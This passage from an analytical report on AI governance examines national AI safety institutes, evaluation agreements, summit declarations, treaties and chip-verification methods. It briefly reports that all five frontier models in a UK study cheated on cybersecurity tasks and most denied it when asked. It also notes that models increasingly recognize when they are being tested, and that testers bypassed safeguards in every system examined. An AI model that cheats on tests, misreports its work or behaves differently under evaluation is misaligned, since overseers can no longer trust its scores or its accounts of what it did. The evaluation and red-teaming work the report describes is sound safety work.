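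The American changes went further. By 2026 the center was also supposed to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In June the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The center hired a director in April and lost him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

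Control has also been moving toward the White House. Around April 2026, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to the same two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could be right, since a tester can gain influence over policy while losing some of its independence.

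The institutes have therefore lasted better as organizations than as sources of public information. No government has closed either of the original two, and the American one survived a change of president. But the new administration changed the American institute's purpose, its leaders and what it publishes without a vote in Congress.

Some of the British institute's work would survive even if a government closed the institute. Its testing software, Inspect, is open source, and a government could not recall the copies other people already have. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect.

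### How an evaluation agreement works

NIST has described the American evaluation agreements in a short press release. The center signs each agreement with a company on the government's behalf. The agreement allows the center to test a model before and after its public release and to do joint research with the company.

The company often gives testers a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards. When the ordinary version refuses to help with a nerve agent, testers learn something about the safeguards, but not whether the model knows enough to be dangerous if someone gets around them. A version that doesn't refuse lets testers measure that knowledge directly, and they can then test the safeguards separately. Developers have good reason to be careful about who receives the version without full safeguards.

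Experts from other parts of the government can join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, which deals with AI and national security. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. The developer receives feedback and the government learns how capable the model is, but NIST does not promise to make anything public.

The agreements don't require a company to act on a bad result. NIST writes that they support "voluntary product improvements", so a company that receives a worrying finding can fix the problem, dispute it or release the model anyway. Britain's institute has the same limitation. In October 2026 the country's AI minister asked companies not to release systems whose risks they can't adequately control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but the request wasn't binding. The European Union is an exception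 among the network's members, because the EU AI Act gives its AI Office power to demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them.

The IAEA can at least cite Iran's legal obligation to admit nuclear inspectors, but a developer that stops sending models to the British institute breaks no law.

### From Bletchley Park to five agreements

The promise to test models, made at the Bletchley Park summit, was separate from the Bletchley Declaration. It came in a statement the British government published on the second day, in which ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies accepted that governments should help test new models before and after release. China signed the Declaration but is not listed on the testing statement. The statement did not name any models, set any dates or specify what access the companies would give. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of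 the leading companies had not yet given Britain's institute pre-release access to their models.

The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, followed in August 2024. They soon led to joint evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the British and American institutes published in late 2024. In one test, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. The institutes explained their methods and cautioned that the results were preliminary.

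On May 5, 2026, the American center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reports that it had already renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. All five companies had been on the Bletchley list, so two and a half years after the summit, half of the companies that joined its general statement had specific agreements with the center. The summit supplied the idea and an early list of willing companies, but the new agreements also had other causes, such as the rapid growth in models' hacking abilities.

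Four months later, the British institute temporarily lost its early access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Cairncross's office at the White House asked the two companies not to share new models with British testers until U.S. agencies had reviewed them. The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, two days before Politico's story. A senior American official defended the request by saying that the companies were American and that the government had treated every new frontier model this way.

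The administration reversed its decision by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. The next day, the British government announced that its scientists were evaluating "the latest generation" of models, after work with developers and the U.S. government. If that included the September models, they had already been public for almost three weeks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Even a short delay can defeat the purpose of a test meant to find problems before release.

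### Counting agreements, tests, reports and changes

A summit host could truthfully report that governments have signed agreements, carried out evaluations, published reports and prompted changes to models. Each needs its own count, because a high count for one is little evidence of a high count for the others.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with leading developers | 5 | No official total |
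| Evaluations done | More than 40 by May 2026 | More than 30 systems by December 2025 |
| Reports on named models | At least 3, but publication has stopped | No official total; publication continues |
| Changes made to models after a test | No total; companies have described a few | No total; the institute has found "dozens" of faults |

The number of agreements is the most reliable figure. The American figure excludes a research agreement with Scale AI, which develops tests, because Scale does not submit its own frontier model for evaluation.

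Outsiders can't check NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations, because NIST has published no list and doesn't say what it counts as one evaluation. Testing one model's hacking skills and then its knowledge of biology could count as one or two. The total covers tests done before and after release, so outsiders can't tell how many came early enough to affect a launch. It also includes tests of unreleased models. Listing those would reveal companies' plans, but that reason for secrecy doesn't apply to models that anyone can now use.

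The British figure, from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, counts systems rather than evaluations, so it isn't directly comparable. A country that tests ten models four times each can report 40 evaluations, while one that tests 30 models once each can report only 30, even though it has tested three times as many models.

The American center has published the two joint evaluations from 2024 and a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the center didn't need an agreement to test them. The center may have published several more reports, but most of the 40 or so evaluations remain unpublished. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped releasing its findings.

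The number of changes matters most for safety but is the hardest to find. The best evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the American center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a general method of getting past its safeguards, and that it redesigned that part of the system. These cases show that the agreements can make products safer, but each company chose which cases to describe. A developer that ignored a warning would have had little reason to write about it.

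Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the annual report of Britain's science ministry for the claim that the country's institute has identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" by testing models before release. The government's separate figure of more than 1,000 vulnerabilities counts weaknesses that officials found in the government's own computer systems with the help of AI. Neither figure measures how many AI models developers repaired.

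### What the British tests found

Britain publishes enough for readers to judge some of its institute's work. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the institute reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models in one study had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating matters for the institutes' other results too, because a model that finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut may get a high score without having the skill the test was supposed to measure.

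The institute has also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models that companies keep on their own computers. Recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use the gap to estimate how long it has before an ability that one company controls is available to everyone. Evaluation agreements can't provide much protection after that, because nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies.

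The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. It also reports that the time experts needed to find a general way around the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The institute's advice may have contributed to that increase, but the companies were working on their safeguards anyway, and a comparison of two models can't separate the effects.

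The institute has published unwelcome conclusions and disclosed a problem of its own. In a letter to the prime minister released in November 2026, it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in August and resumed most testing about a month later, with stronger security.

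### Testing together

The network's joint exercises are easier to check than the tests done under agreements, because the members published their methods. In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a supplied text.

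Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025 on whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, nonviolent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. Both another AI model and people who knew the languages judged the answers.

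The safeguards varied by language and type of harm. Participants compared the AI judge with the human reviewers and found that its reliability also varied. An institute that tested only in English, or trusted an automated judge everywhere, could miss unsafe answers in other languages. A third exercise, in 2025, again focused on testing methods, this time for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

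These exercises do well on most of the seven questions. The members named the languages and types of harm, described the method, and used models that other researchers can download and test again. The members wouldn't have worked together in this way without the network. But the exercises were meant to improve testing, not to decide whether a particular model was safe to release, and no developer had promised to act on the results. Their effect on risk depends on whether institutes use the better methods on models that matter more.

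### The International AI Safety Report

The scientists' panel launched at Bletchley Park produces the *International AI Safety Report*, one of the summits' most regular outputs. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well people can manage them. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. About 100 experts contribute to each edition, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominate advisers.

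The panel summarizes published research rather than testing models or recommending particular policies, which makes its work unusually easy to check. The authors are named and cite their sources, so a reader can look up a claim and decide whether the evidence supports it. The 2026 edition reports that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and METR's list also has twelve. It also warns that testing before release has become harder because models more often recognize when they are being tested. The British study of cheating gives another reason to be cautious about test scores.

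Outsiders can establish much less about the panel's influence. Officials may have changed their plans after reading the reports, or they may have filed them away. Government support is also less secure than the regular publication dates suggest. According to TIME, the United States declined to back the 2026 edition after supporting the first. The British institute provides the report's secretariat, so another edition could be difficult to produce if the British government lost interest, though people would still have the editions they had already downloaded.

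### Secrecy and the number 40

Governments have good reasons for keeping some test results secret. A detailed report on how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help an attacker do the same. Publishing a way around a company's safeguards before the company has fixed it would put people at risk. Companies might also refuse to hand over versions of their models that lack safeguards if they expected their commercial secrets to appear in a government report.

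Tests can also lose their value once they become public, because a model might do well from having seen the answers. In October 2026, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark, the first from its February 2025 agreement with the American center. It has 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale's head of policy said the company keeps the data out of circulation because models learn from widely distributed tests.

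The same project shows that a tester can protect the questions and still report results. Scale evaluated about 30 models, which answered about half of the questions accurately on average. The best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use. Readers can't rerun the test without the questions, but they learn much more from these results than from a count of the models tested.

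The American government has withheld more than dangerous technical details. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that in August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents. The same office had asked companies to withhold models from Britain, and its director co-manages the American center.

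Critics conclude that the public has to take too much on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still depend entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. That goes too far, because government institutes also test models and have found faults that companies then fixed. But an unpublished evaluation is not much help to someone outside government who wants to check a new American model.

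There are strong reasons to keep methods of attack secret, but only weak ones to withhold basic facts about the testing. The American center published evaluations of leading models in 2024, and Britain still publishes results on cyber and biological risks. Models have since become more capable, so some findings that were safe to publish then may be dangerous now. But an attacker would probably gain little from knowing how many of the 40 evaluations took place before a model's release, or how many led a developer to fix something.

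## How to read AI declarations, dated pledges and treaties

Governments and companies keep many test results secret but publish nearly all of their promises, so anyone can apply the seven questions to the wording. Most of the work is finding the operative words, which are the verb, whoever it applies to, and any phrase that excuses them from it. A signatory that "recognizes" or "acknowledges" something doesn't have to do anything. One that "encourages" something is asking somebody else to act. "Commit" and the treaty word "shall" create a duty, but if "as appropriate" follows, whoever has the duty may get to decide when it applies.

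### Summit declarations

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments wrote that developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. The governments also "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Neither phrase commits anyone to test a model before releasing it. For their own part, the governments mostly promised to support research and keep talking. They also wrote that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, which is the easiest line to check. Many of them did meet that year, in Seoul.

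The countries that signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. They also said they would make AI more accessible, prevent market monopolies and encourage uses of AI that are good for workers. These are reasonable aims, but it is hard to think of a policy that would plainly break the pledge. A government could defend subsidizing its largest AI company as a way to make AI more accessible, or breaking that company up as a way to prevent a monopoly.

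The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 is no firmer, because the signatories set no common measure of whether AI's benefits are spreading.

### What the number of endorsers measures

Hosts and reporters count signatures because there is little else to count. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed. For Paris, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries, and TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) reported 61 three days later. New Delhi's total was first reported as 88 and later as 91. Governments can sign late, and some totals may include organizations such as the European Union and the African Union Commission, which both signed in Paris. Totals are therefore hard to compare unless each one comes with a date and a rule about who counts.

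The number of signatories to a declaration measures how many governments found the text acceptable, not how much they can do about AI. China and Monaco each count once on the list of Paris signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published. The absence of the United States lowers the total by only one, although most of the leading developers are American.

The number of signatories also doesn't show why a government stayed out. The United States and Britain both refused to sign in Paris, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and wanted governments to put growth ahead of safety. Britain objected partly because the statement did too little about security. Its spokesman also said that Britain "agreed with much of the Leaders' Declaration", quoted in City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit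 agreement*. Britain may have agreed with more of the text than some of the governments that signed it.

The number of endorsers roughly tripled between the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits. The hosts had changed the subject by then, so the increase is poor evidence that more governments now agree about safety. Some may have endorsed the later text because it was easier to accept. Both the United States and China endorsed the Bletchley Park declaration, and an agreement between those two alone to test models before release could be worth more than a declaration with many endorsers.

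### Pledges without an end state

AI companies made two promises of their own, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. The data would be useful because governments that want to prepare for changes in employment need to know which work people are handing over to AI. Testing in more languages would be useful because the testing exercise led by Singapore had already shown that safeguards vary between languages.

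Neither commitment has a defined end state. A company could say it has kept both by publishing a single chart of how people use its model and testing the model in one additional language, even if it was doing these things anyway. Anthropic had been publishing reports on how people use its models for a year before the summit, so another such report is weak evidence that the summit changed anything. Ten months after the summit, a checker could collect examples of companies sharing data and testing in other languages, but could not tell which companies had kept their word. The drafters could have prevented this by naming the languages, requiring a published score for each and setting a deadline.

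The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026 is much more detailed, but it isn't a product of the AI summit series. President Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, and many participants joined by video. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), builds on earlier agreements, including the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks.

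The signatories agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and to create a public repository. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Anyone could confirm that the repository was online or that a government had opened a channel, but the signatories set no date for either. They also don't say who will run the repository or decide which findings are sensitive. Judging by how little the American testing center publishes, a government could treat a great deal as sensitive.

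The developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting tests by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that refusing such tests is consistent with its existing practices.

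The developers also promised to install fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The end state is fairly clear, because a company either can stop its model or it can't. But outsiders can't check this, because the developers didn't promise to demonstrate the mechanism to anyone. The promise also covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded. The developers merely "acknowledge the risk" that people will strip the safeguards from those copies.

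The signatories also promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognized. This is the strictest language in the document, but it has no effect in a country without such standards. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories did not agree on any shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks force.

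Less than a month has passed, too little time to build a common testing framework. The most visible change so far is in the list of names. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the statement is still open to others. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Neither government explains the difference, so the company may have withdrawn or been left out by mistake.

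The wording also varies between copies. In the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree on the urgency of results in several areas, including "verification", a word missing from the Canadian copy. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the sentence describes a consensus and contains no promise, and one government may have posted an earlier draft. But anyone who wants to hold the signatories to a text should first check which version they signed.

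That same day, Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" ("de tous") on three priorities. About 50 people took part, but the list of signatories is much shorter. The U.S. treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Paris commitments, which include a promise about independent evaluation, and have since agreed to hire outside auditors. Hiring auditors fits that promise, but the companies agreed to it under an American accord they had signed six weeks before the Paris meeting.

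### Pledges with dates

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a national agreement, not a summit result, but it is a useful comparison because some of its promises now have deadlines, while the recent summit texts have almost none. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it on September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

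*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document under which companies should set up four layers of checks. The first layer is internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

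This is a sensible design, because each layer can catch mistakes in the ones below it. But the accord is not legally binding. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on dates when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3, and the White House published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five items.

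| Deadline | What each company promised | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the team exists, if the company announces it. A company might count a team it already had. |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if either side makes it public. The terms of the contract would probably stay private. |
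| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself, because the promise is to announce it |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | That the committee met, if the company reports it |

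Only the roadmap has to be public. The last item is the weakest because the companies promised only that they "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee never met could still say it had aimed for a meeting.

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and that is the most important date. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, give it nothing to examine until 2028 and still meet every deadline. Even a finished audit would be limited by the auditor's access, and the companies haven't promised to publish the results.

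The order of the deadlines is also odd. Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later be judging its own work. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, probably before any audit is complete. There may be a good reason to hire the auditor early, since it needs time to learn how the company's systems work. A deadline for the first audit report would remove most of the doubt.

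The same promise can also require more change at one company than at another. OpenAI already had a Safety Advisory Group when it signed, so a new internal team might not change much there. xAI had no comparable body in mid-2026, so setting up all four layers would be a substantial change. The White House published no baseline for any of the companies, so anyone who wants to measure the difference in February will need a record of what each company has now.

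### A treaty with one ratification

The closest AI equivalent to counting ratifications of nuclear treaties is counting ratifications of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature on September 5, 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. States that join the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

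On October 23, 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Of these, only the European Union had ratified the convention, which it did on May 15, 2026, during a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union isn't a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including three of the fifteen that are members. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the convention then enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after the October count, it could not enter into force before February 1, 2027. For it to be in force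 when the Geneva summit opens in June 2027, the fifth ratification would have to arrive by the end of February. Some websites wrongly describe the convention as already in force.

The convention's 21 signatories make it look stronger than it is, because signing doesn't bind a state to carry it out. Counting only one ratification, however, understates its reach, because the European Union's ratification covers the territory of its 27 member countries within the limits of the Union's powers. None of the 27 has signed separately.

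The AI summits did not produce the convention, but they may have helped it gain signatures. Canada and Japan both signed on February 11, 2025, the last day of the Paris summit. If they chose that date because leaders were meeting, the summit acted as a deadline for signing, as the nuclear summits did for ratifications, but on a smaller scale.

The convention's reporting duty is better than anything in the summit declarations. Under Article 24, reprinted in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done. A conference of the parties decides on the format, so the reports should be easier to compare than the nuclear summits' progress reports. No party's two years have begun yet. If the convention enters into force in June 2027, the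 first reports could arrive as late as June 2029. Article 24 doesn't require anyone to publish them.

Each party to the convention must appoint at least one independent body of its own, with the powers and resources it needs, to oversee compliance. The convention does not provide for international inspectors. Parties are to settle disagreements about the convention's meaning through negotiation or other peaceful means.

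Article 3 exempts much of what worries people about the most advanced models. The convention doesn't cover national defense, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also doesn't cover research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer training a new frontier model would usually be exempt until the model is released.

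Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, and the European Union will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has said only that it will take "other appropriate measures". The duties are often soft, even when they use the word "shall". Each party "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote the reliability" of AI systems, and must require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate". A party could therefore ratify in good faith and change very little, as a government can with the nuclear Amended Convention.

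The convention was drafted mainly to address harms such as discrimination, unlawful surveillance and threats to democratic institutions, so it would be unfair to call it a failed attempt to control frontier models. But anyone who cites it as the AI equivalent of the nuclear treaty should mention that it is not yet in force and that, even if it were, it would not restrict most frontier development.

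### The texts side by side

A reader can put the first five questions to each text before anyone has had time to keep or break a promise.

| Text | What changes? | From what baseline to what end state? | By when? | Who can check? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Governments support safety research and keep meeting | Neither stated | Next meeting in 2024 | Anyone, for the meeting | Yes. A government can stop taking part. |
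| Paris summit statement (2025) | Governments favor open, inclusive and ethical AI | Neither stated | No date | Nobody, because almost any policy fits | Yes. A government can change its policy. |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Governments support spreading AI's benefits | Neither stated | No date | Nobody, for the same reason | Yes. The terms are voluntary. |
| New Delhi company commitments (2026) | Companies share usage data and test in more languages | Neither stated | No date | Anyone, but only for what companies publish | Yes. A company can stop. |
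| Paris Call (November 2026) | Signatories publish findings, share a repository and install shutdown mechanisms | No baseline. The repository is the clearest end state. | No date | Anyone, for the repository. Only the company, for shutdown. | Yes. No penalty for leaving. |
| White House accord, with December deadlines (2026) | Companies add teams, auditors, standards and board reviews | No baseline. Each item has an end state, but the audits have none. | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | Anyone, for the roadmap. The rest depends on disclosure. | Yes. A company can dismiss its auditor. |
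| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Parties adopt measures to protect rights and appoint an oversight body | No baseline. The oversight body is the clearest end state. | First report within two years of joining | Anyone, for ratifications. Other parties, for the reports. | Yes. A party can leave with three to four months' notice. |

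## How to write an AI deliverable about chips and computing power

None of the recent AI texts includes a baseline, so nobody can measure how much progress their signatories have made. A promise about chips could include one, because the processors that train and run the most capable models are physical objects with serial numbers. A drafter can ask how many a country has and where they are, as participants in the nuclear summits could ask about reactor fuel.

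### Why chips resemble nuclear material

Very few companies can make these chips, so inspectors can start counting there. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Large numbers of chips are also hard to run in secret. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, AI chips launched in 2022, draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, and the building has to get rid of all that power as heat.

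Each chip is numbered, like each fuel assembly in a research reactor, so a list of chips should exactly match those on site, provided the owner records every sale and breakdown.

A number of chips is much harder to interpret than an amount of HEU. HEU has few civilian uses, and governments broadly agree that there should be less of it. AI chips have many good uses, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observed that training a model for social benefit looks the same from outside as training one for crime. Counting chips shows where the computing power is, but checking a promise about how people use it requires other methods, which are less ready.

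### From declaration to report

A signatory would start by declaring the address and owner of each site and the serial number of every chip above a stated performance. U.S. export rules contain a small precedent. The general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs, but data centers approved under one special program must keep them and report twice a year (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

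An auditor then compares the declaration with sales records, because an inspector who works only from the owner's list won't look for a chip that isn't on it. Chips often pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the user, so the auditor follows a random sample of serial numbers through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse receipts. National trade statistics can help too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. But people can forge documents, and Avellar and Grunewald rate documentary checks as weak on their own.

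Inspectors next visit the sites at short notice and check chips of their own choosing. With more warning, an owner could move chips before the visit. Drafters can easily leave out these requirements. The Chip Security Act, a U.S. bill against smuggling that Congress was still negotiating in November 2026, calls only for "periodic" audits and lists even those as one option among several, as *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) points out.

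Inspectors could also have the chips sent to them. Under a random return request, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship named chips to a nearby embassy, which would be difficult if the chips were secretly in another country. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective. But Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded that mail-in inspections are not secure enough. The method's reliability depends heavily on whether embassy staff can recognize a relabeled chip.

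Satellites and electricity records can help inspectors find undeclared data centers, but they can't show what is inside. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, because such large cooling equipment looks odd on a small building. At 1 megawatt, the equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. One automated classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size. In electricity records, cryptocurrency mining can look like a data center because it also draws a large, steady load.

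Finally, the inspectors report their results. They can publish how many chips each country declared, how many they checked and how many were missing, while keeping addresses and floor plans confidential.

### A chip ledger

Suppose an owner declares 10,000 chips and 100 of them, or 1%, are gone. An inspector who checks one chip at random has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. For *n* checks:

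**Chance of finding at least one gap ≈ 1 − 0.99ⁿ**

With 300 checks, the chance is about 95%. The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing and very little on the length of the list.

| Chips declared | Chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 300 |
| 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 2,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 |

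This means sampling takes little work, but it can mislead a drafter who thinks only in percentages. One percent of a million chips is 10,000 chips, enough to fill a 10-megawatt data center. A promise that covers large countries should therefore also state the largest acceptable gap as a number of chips.

A gap can come from a retired chip rather than a smuggled one. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would retire 45 a year. If the owner kept no record of them, a random check of 300 chips would have about a three-in-four chance of finding at least one innocent gap. The promise should therefore require a record of every retired chip and give the owner a fixed number of days to explain a gap.

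The calculation also holds only if the inspector can recognize a real chip. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers to China illegally (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the men put thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. Before a government inspection, one of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. The charges are unproven, but the method would fool any inspector who only reads stickers, so all 300 checks could pass even if every real server were gone.

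A better check is to switch the chip on and have it sign a random message from the inspector. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that lets them do this, but a replica can't sign the message. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading the serial number first, then using the signed reply as confirmation.

The same key lets a trusted server check a chip's location remotely. The server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than remote location checks did.

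These remote checks work only while the chip is running and connected, so they can't track a chip stored in a warehouse. Someone with physical access might also extract the chip's key and use it on another machine to respond in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by tiny differences in their hardware instead, but they have tested this only on a small scale.

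The industry is divided about whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the Chip Security Act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, an association member, privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Avellar and Grunewald note, however, that the company has confirmed it is building such location software.

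### A ceiling on training compute

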